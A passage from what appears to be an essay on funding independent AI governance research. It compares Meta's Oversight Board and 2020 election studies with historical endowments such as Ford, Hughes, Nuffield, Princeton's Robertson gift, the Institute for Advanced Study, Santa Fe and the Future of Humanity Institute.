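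Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. *Science* published the results in July 2023, together with two other papers from the project, and *Nature* published a fourth. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented the findings as further evidence that the company's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. But three months is a short time to change someone's politics, so the experiment could not settle that question.

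Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In an article that *Science* published alongside the papers, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission".

Wagner's main concern was that Meta controlled the raw data and its employees knew far more about it than the outsiders did. For example, an academic who wants to measure how often people see false stories might ask for the number of times users shared them. Meta may hold a much better measure, such as how long each story stayed on people's screens. If the academic doesn't know it exists and nobody at Meta mentions it, the study will use the worse measure, even though no one has lied or broken the agreement.

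Meta also controlled the algorithm the academics were studying. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to it around the election, while the feed experiment was running. The changes reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that spread less of it than usual.

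Suppose, for example, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 10% of what people see in the algorithm's feed but only 6% during the emergency, and that they supply 8% of a chronological feed in both periods. An experiment during the emergency would find that switching to the chronological feed increases exposure to these sources by two percentage points, while the same experiment in normal times would find a decrease of two points.

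Guess and colleagues replied that they had measured the effect of the algorithm Meta was actually using during the election, and that they had warned in their paper that results could differ in other circumstances. That is a fair defence of the experiment. Meta had also announced some of its emergency measures, so there is little reason to think it took them to influence the study. But the criticism weakens any general claim that Meta's algorithm protects people from untrustworthy news. It also shows that a company can change a study's result by changing its product, even without touching the data.

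### Means of influence in the two cases

| Means of influence | Oversight Board trust | 2020 election studies |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal of money | Meta decides whether to top up the trust | A single project, for which the outside academics took no pay from Meta |
| Appointments | Meta appoints the trustees and can direct them to resign at certain times | The two lead academics chose the other outsiders |
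| Mandate | Decisions about content, which the Board can widen only with Meta's consent | The platforms' effects on one election |
| Choice of researchers and questions | The Board chooses among users' appeals and Meta's referrals | Outside academics and Meta's researchers, within what Meta could measure |
| Access to data | Meta supplies internal information | Meta held the raw data |
| Value of the asset given | Meta approves the investment plan and can swap assets for others of equal value | No asset |

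The academics were better protected than the Board against pressure through money and appointments, but access gave Meta influence over both.

### Whether AI governance research can do without access

Wallsten's solution is to study questions that researchers can answer with public information. This is more realistic for AI than it was for Facebook's feed, because anyone can send questions to a released chatbot and record its answers. Researchers can therefore test many of its dangers without the company's permission.

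Researchers can also sometimes work around a company's refusal to cooperate. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that used a browser extension to reorder volunteers' feeds on X without the company's help. People who saw fewer hostile political posts felt warmer towards the opposing party. The study had about 1,250 participants, far fewer than the experiment on Meta's platforms, but X had no control over its design or over what data the researchers received.

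But a public chatbot may behave very differently from the model a company uses internally, and researchers still need a company's records to answer some questions, such as whether it skipped a promised safety test. If researchers always did without access, only the companies could study these sensitive subjects.

Wallsten is right that access has drawbacks, and the Oversight Board's difficulties suggest that they can be more serious than he allows. Meta's confidential briefings helped the Board do its work but also gave Meta a reason to keep the Board from working with rival companies. Scholars who sign confidentiality agreements with one AI company could face similar objections when they try to study another. An institute might therefore be wise to have most of its scholars work only with public information and a small, separate team handle confidential records.

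An endowment would help a little with access to company data. If a company refuses to share its data, a scholar with a secure salary loses one paper and can move on to another subject. A junior academic whose next grant depends on that paper has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with the company.

A law would help more, because it can take the decision away from the company. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a national regulator to approve their request for data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The research must concern serious risks to society in the EU or ways to reduce them, and a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. A similar rule for AI developers could cover safety tests and records of accidents. Researchers would still need to know what data exists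 to ask for it, so the rule should also require companies to publish a list of the records they keep.

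## Earlier endowments from company fortunes: Ford, Hughes, Nuffield and Robertson

Meta created its trust in 2019, too recently for anyone to know how such a gift fares after the donor has died or lost interest. Four older endowments have reached that stage. The Ford family, Howard Hughes and Lord Nuffield gave away shares in companies they had built, and Marie Robertson gave Princeton University $35 million from a grocery fortune. None of the donors could take the money back, but they and their heirs kept very different amounts of control.

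### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, Henry Ford's son, founded the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its aim was very broad. Fortune's *Real story of how Ford family, Ford Foundation ended decades-long estrangement* (2024) quotes it as "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare".

The Ford family wanted to pass on the car company without paying heavy estate taxes. According to EBSCO's *Ford Foundation*, they split their shares into two classes, 5% with votes and 95% without. They planned to leave the non-voting shares to the foundation and the voting shares to their children and grandchildren. After Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, the foundation owned most of Ford Motor Company but could not elect any directors. Estimates of the stake's value range from $474 million, in *The Ford Foundation*, to almost $493 million, in *This Day In History*.

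The family could therefore influence the foundation in two ways. Family members sat on its board, and the family elected the company's directors, who decided how much the company paid in dividends.

Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, loosened both. He ran the company and, from 1950, chaired the foundation's board. During the 1950s he voluntarily gave people outside the family a majority on the board, according to *Foundation Watch*, published by the conservative Capital Research Center, which thinks this was a mistake. The foundation began selling its shares in the company to the public in January 1956, and he stepped down as chairman that May.

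The buyers of the Ford Foundation's shares received votes that the foundation had never had. *Ford Motor Company Stockholders and Stock, 1903-1956*, a guide from The Henry Ford museum, lists 10.2 million new common shares with three-fifths of the votes, which left two-fifths for the family's class. The new shares made up only about 22% of the old non-voting class, so the foundation still depended heavily on the company after the first sale.

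Ford resigned as a trustee in December 1976. In a letter to the other trustees, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that its work, and that of the universities it supported, hardly reflected this. He also warned that its staff were becoming closed to outside ideas. By then he was the last member of his family on a board of 14, so he had little power to change the foundation.

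Outsiders thus gained control about 20 years after the founding, and the last Ford left after 40. The family lost control because the donor's grandson gave up a majority he could have kept, not because the gift was irrevocable. An AI company might be less willing to give up a majority, because the scholars it endowed would be studying the company itself, whereas Edsel Ford did not set up his foundation to study the car industry.

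Jane Takes On History's *Why Not Start a Charitable Foundation?* (2024) says the Ford Foundation had "gone rogue", but its purpose was so broad that it is hard to say which promise it broke. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* notes that Henry Ford II had perhaps done more than anyone to create the foundation he was criticising. Still, a board that is no longer accountable to its donor may not be accountable to anyone.

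According to the Capital Research Center, the resignation inspired the businessman John Olin to limit the life of his own foundation. A spend-down fund can serve both a donor's wishes and researchers' independence, since people the donor chose will probably spend most of the money.

### The Howard Hughes Medical Institute

Howard Hughes kept control of the company he gave away. In 1953 the US Air Force was alarmed by the management of his firm, an important defence contractor, and gave him 90 days to fix it. On the last day, he created Hughes Aircraft Company and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, gave the institute all the aircraft company's shares, and made himself the institute's only trustee.

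The gift also brought large tax deductions. The US tax authority, the IRS, at first refused to exempt the institute from tax. It called the arrangement "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income", according to CAFE's *An Imposition on the Kindhearted American People*. The IRS reversed its decision in 1957.

The institute began with an $18 million debt to Hughes. The journalist Joel Brinkley reported in a magazine article from about 1986 that it had to pay most of its early income from the aircraft company back to another of his businesses. It spent very little on research until after Hughes died in 1976.

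| Year | Spending on medical research |
|---|---|
| First full year | Less than $45,000 |
| 1975 | About $3 million |
| 1981 | $18 million |
| 1982 | $39.5 million |
| 1983 | $56 million |
| 1986 | More than $180 million (planned) |

The 1975 figure comes from *Donald Fredrickson* in The Scientist, and the others come from Brinkley. Even the 1982 sum was less than 1% of what the aircraft company sold for three years later.

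Hughes did this without interfering in the science. George Thorn, the institute's part-time president, told Brinkley that Hughes never showed an interest in any particular disease. Thorn and other physicians chose the researchers, mostly on the recommendation of colleagues and friends. They had considerable freedom, but their budget was very small because Hughes, as the only trustee, decided what the institute did with its one asset, and a firewall around grants would not have changed that.

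Hughes also refused to say who should succeed him. Under the founding certificate, only he could name new trustees or decide how to choose them. The case that followed, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), records how his own staff tried to fill the gap:

1. In 1968 a lawyer on the institute's executive committee wrote a bylaw letting the committee name new trustees if Hughes failed to. Nobody told Hughes.
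2. Hughes found out in 1969 and was furious. In 1970 he had the bylaws revoked and forced the lawyer off the committee.
3. A similar sentence appeared in new bylaws in 1971. Hughes by then communicated almost entirely through a few aides, and no one could later recall him approving it.
4. In 1978, two years after Hughes died, Delaware's attorney general asked the court to name a new trustee. Shortly afterwards, the committee relied on the 1971 sentence to abolish the post of trustee and take control itself.

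The attorney general then also challenged the committee's move. In January 1984 Chancellor Grover Brown ruled that Hughes had never adopted the sentence. The committee therefore had no power to take over, and the court would have to appoint trustees. Brown disliked the task and wrote that choosing a single successor would require "the wisdom of a Solomon".

According to HHMI's website, the court instead appointed eight trustees, who served for life. They included the president of the University of Chicago and a former chairman of the chemical company DuPont, but also Hughes's cousin and one of his former aides. The eight elected a ninth, a retired chairman of the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

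The new board soon decided to sell Hughes Aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *'For Sale' Sign Makes Hughes Aircraft Jittery* (1985) explained that the trustees had a legal duty not to keep all of the charity's money in one investment. The IRS was also pressing for a sale. In June 1985 General Motors agreed to pay $2.7 billion in cash and 50 million new shares. The sale left the institute with an endowment of $5.2 billion, nearly half of it initially in General Motors shares.

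Hughes left no valid will, but because his gift was irrevocable, the aircraft company belonged to the institute and his heirs could not claim it. But the gift could not make Hughes use the company for medical research while he was alive. The institute became a serious research funder only after someone else appointed the trustees, which depended on a missing clause and a judge's decision. According to Brinkley, the institute's officers had increased spending during the lawsuit partly in the hope of impressing the judge.

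### The American rules of 1969

Hughes took a common practice to an extreme. During the 1950s and 1960s, advisers told business owners to give shares to foundations that the owners ran. The owner received a tax deduction, the family avoided estate tax, and the foundation's shares helped the family keep control of the business. *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000), by a lawyer who testified at the congressional hearings, quotes a *Business Week* article that openly recommended the method.

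The tax deduction was meant to help charity, but charity often got little. The U.S. *Treasury Department Report on Private Foundations* (1965) concluded that most foundations behaved properly and a minority had serious faults. Its survey of about 1,300 foundations found 213 cases in which a foundation owned at least 20% of a business. About half of those holdings paid the foundation nothing that year.

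Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act, which President Nixon signed on December 30, 1969. Three of its rules are especially relevant to an endowment from a company:

- A private foundation and its insiders, such as large donors and trustees, generally may not buy from, sell to, lend to or rent from each other. This is the ban on self-dealing.
- A foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares.
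- A foundation that mainly makes grants must pay out a minimum each year. The rate was originally 6% of its investments and is now 5%.

The ban on self-dealing applies even when the price is fair. A 1950 law had allowed deals on reasonable terms, but that standard was hard to enforce. If a donor borrows $1 million from the foundation at the rate a bank would charge, the terms look fair, but the foundation may never ask what the money is for, and its staff will hesitate to demand repayment from its founder.

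Under *26 USC 4943*, a foundation that owns too much of a business and still has the excess shares at the end of the period allowed owes a tax of 200% of their value. Foundations that already held large stakes received long grace periods, some of which ran until May 1984, according to the IRS.

Neither Ford nor Hughes fits neatly into this history. The Ford Foundation had begun selling its shares 13 years earlier, and Congress was angry about its grants. *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* (Fishman, 2020) describes how the foundation had given $131,000 to eight former aides of Robert Kennedy after his assassination, and had paid for voter registration in Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland before the city elected its first Black mayor. Congress responded by restricting grants to individuals and grants for voter registration. Civil rights leaders feared that such rules would discourage foundations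 from helping Black communities.

Legislators can still threaten an endowment that is safe from its donor. In 1969 the Senate Finance Committee proposed ending foundations' tax exemptions after 40 years, but the full Senate rejected the idea.

The Hughes institute was a much better example of the problem. Wright Patman, the congressman who led the campaign against foundations, had attacked it since 1962. The institute maintained that the new rules did not apply to it because it was a medical research organisation, not a private foundation. It still owned all of Hughes Aircraft 15 years later.

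Congress also left donors' families in charge of their foundations. It did not adopt a Treasury proposal to limit the families to a quarter of the board seats after 25 years, which would have directly addressed the power over appointments.

The self-dealing ban would be quite useful to an AI governance institute set up as a private foundation, because a donor company could not have the power Meta kept to swap its own property for the trust's. The 20% limit would help much less, because it applies to the share of the company that the foundation owns, not the share of the foundation's money that is in the company. If a company worth $300 billion gave the institute $83 million in shares, the institute would own about 0.03% of the company, far below the limit, even if those shares were its whole endowment.

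### The Nuffield Foundation

The Nuffield Foundation in Britain nearly lost its fortune this way. William Morris, later Lord Nuffield, founded the carmaker Morris Motors. In 1943 he gave the new foundation £10 million of the company's shares, according to Nuffield College's *Lord Nuffield*. Papers Past's *Nuffield Gift*, a report from that year, put the expected income at £400,000 a year, or 4% of the gift.

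The trustees could sell the shares only with Lord Nuffield's written approval, according to the Nuffield Foundation's financial history (2019). Because they could not diversify freely, they began setting aside at least 10% of their annual budget to buy other investments.

After Nuffield died in 1963, the trustees no longer needed his approval, but they kept the shares, presumably out of loyalty. Mergers turned the holding into shares of British Leyland in 1968. The Nuffield Foundation dates the company's first missed final dividend to 1971, and the share price then collapsed. In April 1975 the government announced that it would take over the company, which needed about £1.5 billion over eight years to become competitive (Honest John Classics, *Government to take over Leyland in £1.5bn investment plan*, 1975).

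By 1977 the Nuffield Foundation had £21 million, only a third of which came from the original shares. Nuffield's original £10 million in shares had therefore shrunk to about £7 million over 34 years, while prices rose several times over. In the worst year inflation reached 24%, which cut the buying power of a fixed sum by about a fifth. Without their other investments, the trustees would have had little left to spend.

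Nobody had tried to influence the foundation's research. Nuffield's veto helps to explain why the trustees held so many Morris shares for the first 20 years, but after 1963 the choice was their own. Permission to sell may therefore not be enough for an endowment of AI company shares. The founding documents could require the trustees to sell by a fixed date, so that they would not have to weigh prudent investment against gratitude to the donor.

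A single company's shares can also do very well. The Hughes institute became enormously rich because it kept Hughes Aircraft for 32 years. The two cases therefore do little to show whether selling improves the average return. The stronger reason to sell is that scholars should not have a financial stake in the company they study. Selling only partly solves this, because the largest technology companies now make up a substantial part of any broad portfolio of shares.

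The Nuffield Foundation recovered well enough to create the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. The institute's first £5 million came from Lord Nuffield's car-making fortune. No AI company supplied that grant, so none could threaten to withdraw it.

Wallsten counts the grant as a partial solution to dependence on funders, which seems right. The Nuffield Foundation has an endowment, but the institute began with only a five-year grant and had to keep the foundation interested. To guarantee the same income of about £1 million a year permanently, the foundation would have needed to set aside £25 million, assuming a real return of 4%.

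This route may still be more practical than raising $250 million from AI companies. Older foundations already have the money, and most of them got it from industries that AI governance researchers do not study. However, the researchers would have to compete for it with medicine, education and everything else these foundations support.

### Robertson v. Princeton

Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P grocery chain, created the Robertson Foundation with a gift to Princeton in 1961. The foundation paid for graduate students at the university's school of public affairs to prepare for government careers, especially in international relations. The university chose four of the foundation's seven trustees and the family chose three. Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008) explains that federal tax law forbids a donor's family from controlling this kind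 of foundation.

According to the university, the trustees had no disputed votes for 41 years. Marie's husband, Charles, led the board until shortly before his death in 1981, and the university's president then took over. Their son William came to represent the family's interests.

The dispute began in 2002, when the endowment was approaching $500 million. The board wanted professionals to manage it in place of a volunteer committee that included William Robertson, and he strongly opposed hiring the university's own investment company. That July he and several relatives sued. They also claimed that Princeton had spent $22 million on buildings without the board's permission and had neglected the training of students for federal jobs. *Robertson lawsuit settled* (Ollwerther) reports that they wanted to move the whole endowment to another institution.

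The two sides settled in December 2008, six weeks before the trial, so no court decided who was right. They still disagreed about what had caused the dispute. Shirley Tilghman, Princeton's president, said that William had reinterpreted his father's wishes. William said that university officials had refused for decades to honour their commitment to his parents.

Princeton won sole control of the money, which it still had to spend on the graduate programme. But the settlement took a large sum out of the endowment:

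| Payment from the Robertson money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Family's legal costs | $40 million |
| New foundation to prepare students for government service | $50 million, plus interest |
| Princeton's legal costs beyond what its insurer paid | About $25 million |

Excluding interest, these payments came to about $115 million, or 16% of a fund then worth at least $700 million. The $50 million still went to something close to Marie Robertson's purpose, but the legal costs did not. The two sides together spent more than $80 million on those costs, over twice the original gift, although a dollar was worth much more in 1961.

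The Robertson family never had enough votes to win a decision on the board, but its three seats gave it information and a formal position from which to challenge the majority. The gift's fairly specific purpose also gave it grounds for a challenge. Henry Ford II had neither advantage in 1976, as one of 14 trustees of a foundation whose purpose covered almost any charitable grant.

If AI companies held three of seven board seats at an endowed institute, the mere possibility of a lawsuit might influence its research. Defending a case as expensive as Princeton's would cost $40 million, almost a sixth of a $250 million endowment. The director would have to consider that cost before approving a project that the companies could describe as outside the institute's mandate. Wallsten's ban on donor seats would remove much of this danger, and a broadly worded purpose would reduce it further.

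One advantage of the family's seats was that someone outside the university was watching how it spent the money. If donors have no seats, someone else must be able to challenge trustees who waste the endowment or ignore its purpose. In the Hughes case, the court dismissed the administrator of Hughes's estate from the lawsuit because only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. Public officials oversee many charities and may be slow to act. Delaware's attorney general sued two years after Hughes died, and the ruling took almost six more years.

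## Scholars who set their own agenda: Princeton, Santa Fe and Oxford

Marie Robertson's gift to Princeton University had a specific purpose. Three decades earlier, in 1930, the department store owner Louis Bamberger and his sister Carrie Fuld had paid for a separate institute, soon based in the same town, where scholars could study whatever they liked. From 1984, the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico tried to offer similar freedom without a large endowment. The Future of Humanity Institute tried to do so inside Oxford University from 2005 until the university closed the institute in 2024.

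### The Institute for Advanced Study

Bamberger and Fuld sold the family store in 1929 and planned to found a Jewish medical college near Newark, New Jersey. According to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Carrie Bamberger Frank Fuld*, the educator Abraham Flexner helped change their minds. They gave $5 million, roughly $100 million today, to found the Institute for Advanced Study instead, and Flexner became its first director.

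The Institute for Advanced Study's founding documents, printed in its *Organization and Purpose* (1930), left the donors, Bamberger and Fuld, with far more control than Wallsten's rules would allow. Both sat on the board of 15 trustees, and Bamberger was also president, so he chaired the executive committee and appointed the standing committees. The institute could accept a gift that required it to change its basic purpose only if the gift came from one of them. They also told the trustees they expected to add more money from time to time, which gave the institute a reason to keep them happy.

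The scholars' freedom therefore depended on the donors' restraint. Bamberger and Fuld wrote that they did not want their wishes to "hamper or restrict" the trustees, and they seem to have meant it. They had asked for a graduate school near Newark, but they accepted Flexner's argument for Princeton, and the institute became a place for established scholars rather than students. Restraint was also fairly easy for them, because their fortune came from a department store and mathematicians were unlikely to publish anything that threatened it. An AI company would find it harder to show the same restraint toward researchers who criticize it.

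The director chose the professors, subject to the trustees' approval. Up to three professors could join the board, too few to control it. But once appointed, professors had almost complete freedom. Flexner told a visiting Harvard professor who asked about his duties that he had none, only opportunities. By 1939 each of the institute's three schools ran its own affairs, and the scholars decided how to spend their time.

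### The case for research without set tasks

The best-known defence of this freedom is *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939). Flexner argued that most of the discoveries that eventually helped humanity came from people satisfying their curiosity. His main example was radio. James Clerk Maxwell published the underlying theory in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz detected radio waves in 1887 and 1888, and neither cared about practical uses. In Flexner's view, Guglielmo Marconi, who turned their work into wireless telegraphy, added only "the last technical detail".

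Flexner admitted that free research would waste some money and support some "harmless cranks", but thought the successes were worth far more than the failures cost. His examples cannot show this, because he chose them knowing how they had turned out. They show that very valuable discoveries happen, but not how often. Suppose only one of 100 free scholars discovers anything useful. If the discovery is worth 1,000 times a scholar's salary, it is worth ten times what the institute spent on all 100 salaries. If it is worth 50 times a salary, it is worth half of what the institute spent.

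Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, refused to defend it on the grounds that it was useful, because he thought knowledge was worth pursuing for its own sake. An AI governance institute would struggle to make that argument to its donors, who would expect its research to be useful.

### Does security make scholars idle?

Adam Smith, who had studied at Oxford, argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that endowments made teachers lazy. A teacher who lived on students' fees had to teach well to earn a living, whereas a professor with an endowed salary was paid however badly he taught. Smith complained that most of Oxford's professors had long since given up pretending to teach. He thought self-government made things worse because colleagues would overlook each other's neglect in return for the same favour, an objection that also applies to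 an institute run by its own scholars.

The physicist Richard Feynman raised a different worry about the Institute for Advanced Study in his 1985 memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* He wrote that the brilliant people there had nothing to do but think. When ideas failed to come, they had no students to teach and no experimenters asking them questions, so they felt guilty and got stuck. Feynman valued teaching partly because it let him feel useful while he waited for an idea.

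Flexner said the real danger was overwork, and recalled a member's wife asking whether everyone worked until two in the morning. He also thought that people without ideas would not feel at home at the institute. This is weak evidence, because he was its director and relied on a few anecdotes.

The institute's record is more impressive. According to an official count quoted by the blog The Well-read Naturalist, 33 Nobel laureates and 41 of the first 56 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, had been affiliated with it. But these figures include people who did their best work elsewhere, such as Albert Einstein, who had won his Nobel Prize more than a decade before he arrived. Testing whether security made scholars idle would require comparing their work before and after they joined with the work of equally distinguished scholars who stayed at universities.

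The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, a later director, argues that Flexner unintentionally helped start the nuclear and digital revolutions. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 urging him to start an atomic bomb project, and John von Neumann built one of the first modern computers at the institute. The computer is the better example, because Einstein's letter carried weight thanks to fame he had won before he joined the institute. The institute was also lucky to have money for hiring just as Hitler was driving scholars out of Germany. Flexner credited Hitler with bringing it Einstein, von Neumann and the mathematician Hermann Weyl.

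An endowed institution need not give every scholar a job for life. Wallsten's institute could appoint scholars for five or seven years and ask outside reviewers whether to renew them. That would answer Smith's objection without bringing back the donors' influence. The visitors in Wallsten's plan might help with Feynman's problem, especially if some came from regulators and brought questions they needed to answer.

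The Institute for Advanced Study still seeks donations, although it had net assets of $1.32 billion in June 2025. According to its accounts, it received about $48.7 million in private contributions and grants in the year to June 2024, and donors had restricted the use of almost four-fifths of that money.

### Santa Fe without its endowment

George Cowan, a chemist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, began meeting colleagues in 1982 to plan an institute for problems that crossed disciplines. In *Conception to birth*, a history published by the Santa Fe Institute, German writes that the physicist Murray Gell-Mann wanted $300 million in endowments, which he called "3 units". A 1984 vision statement put the figure at about $250 million, the same sum that Wallsten proposes.

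The Santa Fe Institute never got a large endowment. Wallsten says its founders proved their model and then raised one, and that account is the basis for his advice to do good work before seeking a large gift. The founders held two successful workshops in autumn 1984, and about 90% of the scientists they invited accepted, but donors were much harder to attract. Most of the gifts that followed were between $1,000 and $5,000, many from the institute's own board, and its whole budget for 1985 was $83,000.

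The institute survived by finding three smaller funders in 1986 and 1987:

- The US Department of Energy gave $250,000 a year for four years. Cowan knew its head of research from a White House advisory council.
- The National Science Foundation gave the same yearly amount for several years.
- The bank Citicorp gave $1 million over four years for research in economics.

The Citicorp grant shows how a funder can shape a scholar-led agenda without giving orders. John Reed, who was about to become the bank's chief executive, wanted to know why its economists had failed to foresee its losses in Latin America. He paid for a workshop of ten economists and ten scientists in 1987, and then for a research programme whose leader became the institute's first resident fellow. The programme still exists, but the research networks the scientists had planned on subjects such as immunology and cognition never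 fully took shape. Research on the bank's problem received steady funding before most of the scholars' own ideas did, though Reed did not choose the findings and the scholars may well have taken up economics anyway.

The lack of money also affected staffing. In a 1997 interview for Web of Stories, Gell-Mann said that he had expected permanent professors, as at Princeton, but by then his colleagues wanted no long-term senior posts. He called that decision "silly", because few people would leave a senior university job without some assurance that they could stay long. Yet he thought a small permanent staff had kept the institute flexible, so failing to raise the endowment did some good. The institute later kept several professors for many years, and by about 2015 it had 12 in residence, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Sonnet and Ian McKinnon are generous and long-time supporters of SFI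 science*.

### Living on members and large gifts

More than 25 companies, governments and nonprofits now belong to the institute's Applied Complexity Network. Wallsten reports that explicit rules keep them from directing the institute's research. Membership gives them contact with the scholars. The Santa Fe Institute's *Applied Complexity* lists meetings that members organise jointly with the institute, places at its summer school, and workshops designed for a single firm. In an AI governance institute, such workshops would let companies regularly explain their side to the scholars who judge them, and their critics would need the same access.

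The institute's income varies enormously from year to year, as figures from its tax filings in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* show.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $10.3 million | $12.5 million | −$2.2 million |
| 2020 | $12.3 million | $10.5 million | +$1.8 million |
| 2021 | $57.8 million | $12.0 million | +$45.7 million |
| 2022 | $11.4 million | $15.4 million | −$4.0 million |
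| 2023 | $9.2 million | $16.7 million | −$7.4 million |
| 2024 | $51.8 million | $17.0 million | +$34.8 million |

The institute ran deficits in three of these six years but had a large surplus overall. The deficits may look worse than they were, because nonprofits often record a multi-year gift in full when the donor pledges it. In 2022 and 2023, the institute could therefore have been spending money it had already counted in 2021.

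The institute's dependence on donors is more worrying than its deficits. It received 72% of its revenue for the whole period in just two years. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $84.4 million. Even if it could invest all of that, a 5% draw would yield $4.2 million, a quarter of what it spent that year.

Some of the Santa Fe Institute's largest donors have helped to govern it. Bill Miller, a former chairman of the trustees, paid for the professorship that the institute's president holds, according to the institute's *Bill Miller III*. Ian McKinnon, who gave $2.5 million with Sonnet McKinnon in 2015, was vice-chair of the board in 2024. The institute is Wallsten's main precedent, but it does not follow his first rule, that donors should have no seats.

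This has probably done little harm in Santa Fe, because a theory of how cities or immune systems grow rarely offends a donor. The institute has also "in general avoided becoming involved in matters of policy", as the novelist and trustee Cormac McCarthy wrote in its operating principles, which Wallsten quotes. An institute that assessed AI companies' safety promises could not avoid conflict in this way, so we can learn little from Santa Fe's survival about how well its funding model would protect controversial research.

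### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study the largest risks to humanity. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but most of its money came from outside donors, including Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded largely by a co-founder of Facebook. Wallsten calls the institute arguably the most influential AI governance research group in the world.

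One of its researchers, Stuart Armstrong, was the lead author of *Racing to the Precipice*, which models AI development as a race in which teams can move faster by taking less care over safety. Wallsten describes it as the standard formal model of such races. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, began inside the institute.

The institute closed in three stages:

1. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring.
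2. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.
3. In April 2024 the university closed the institute.

The first stage did much of the damage. If a fifth of an institute's staff leave each year and it cannot replace them, only about half remain after three years, and closing it may then seem like a minor administrative step.

The institute blamed its closure on administrative friction with the faculty. Wallsten largely agrees, arguing that Oxford's rules for managing professors and degree courses did not suit a centre with its own donors and a higher public profile than its host department. He says neither poor work nor a lack of funds caused the closure. But his sources for these events are the institute's own final report, Wikipedia and a database of grants, so the faculty's side is missing. The faculty could have had reasonable concerns, for example about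 its obligations to staff whose pay depended on short-term gifts.

Other accounts cite controversies about the director. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent in the 1990s, which caused a public outcry. This may have influenced the decision on contracts later that year, but it cannot explain a freeze that began in 2020. Friction with the faculty fits the timing better, but does not explain why the two sides failed to settle their differences in more than three years.

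None of these explanations involves a donor withdrawing money. The faculty controlled the institute's hiring and contracts, so it could close the institute, and donors who wanted to give more could not overrule it. An endowment would not have prevented this if the university had held the money and employed the staff.

The Institute for Advanced Study avoided this risk while still benefiting from a university. When it opened in 1933 it borrowed rooms from Princeton's mathematicians, but Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that the Institute had "no organic connection" with the university. Princeton could not have dismissed Einstein, even if it had taken back the rooms. GovAI gained similar protection by becoming a separate organisation in 2021, three years before its former host closed.

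Independence from a host costs money. Administration, premises and other overheads take up about 45% of Wallsten's budget, and a university might provide some of these services more cheaply. A new institute could rent offices and buy library access from a university while keeping its own board, bank account and employment contracts.

### What free choice leaves open

Letting scholars choose their questions keeps a funder or a nervous director from steering them towards safe subjects, but it does not affect who is chosen as a scholar. Cowan said of the Santa Fe workshops that "we were picking the people, not the topics", and many of those people came through the founders' friends and colleagues. By 1985 one trustee was uneasy about how many board members came from Los Alamos, and another thought there were too many physical scientists.

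A shared outlook can narrow research even when scholars are free to choose their own topics. The Future of Humanity Institute attracted people who worried about catastrophes, and presumably appealed to donors with the same concern. Equally free labour lawyers might have spent those years studying how employers use AI. Wallsten would draw his first five scholars from at least three disciplines, which should help, but an economist and a computer scientist can still have the same opinion of AI companies. Separate selection panels, each filling one or two posts, would make it harder for one group of friends to choose everyone. They would also limit industrial selection, in which a company's money helps researchers who already share its views to dominate a field.

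The companies can also offer the scholars jobs. Flexner warned in 1930 that poor salaries were driving able people out of universities, but he did not try to match what lawyers or businesspeople earned, because he thought academic life had other attractions. Wallsten budgets about $250,000 a year for each senior scholar, in line with what the Santa Fe Institute paid several of its professors in 2024. AI companies can pay much more. If they offered each of the ten senior scholars $500,000, matching those offers would cost another $2.5 million a year, which would require another $50 million of endowment at a 5% draw.

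A company could weaken the institute by hiring its best critic. The hope of an offer may matter more, because a scholar who wants to work for a company next year has a reason to criticize it less now. Wallsten asks the first scholars to commit for at least three years, which is short enough that many would soon be thinking about their next employer. Longer contracts would reduce this pressure. So would a rule that scholars could not join a company within a year of publishing an assessment of it, though that rule might put off good applicants.

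### Research for governments

Flexner's argument suits mathematics better than public policy. More than twenty years passed between Maxwell's theory and Hertz's experiments, and the delay harmed nobody. But a legislature that has to vote on an AI law next spring cannot wait for scholars to take an interest in the subject.

Wallsten shares some of this concern. He warns that scholars left to themselves often confuse interesting questions with important ones, and notes that RAND's nuclear strategists had a common aim, to reduce the chance of a catastrophic war. He also cites Diana Rhoten's 2004 study of six interdisciplinary university centres. The centres had enough money and motivated researchers, but most were loose collections of individuals rather than teams working on a well-defined problem.

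Santa Fe's history somewhat supports the warning. Cowan became interested in a new institute partly because he was frustrated by how little science influenced the White House, yet the institute he founded mostly avoids policy. But *Racing to the Precipice* came from scholars with a great deal of freedom, and it dealt with a question that governments now take seriously. Wallsten complains that such models still lack evidence and give policymakers little practical help. A free scholar may reasonably lose interest in a model after publishing it and leave the dull work of testing it to someone else.

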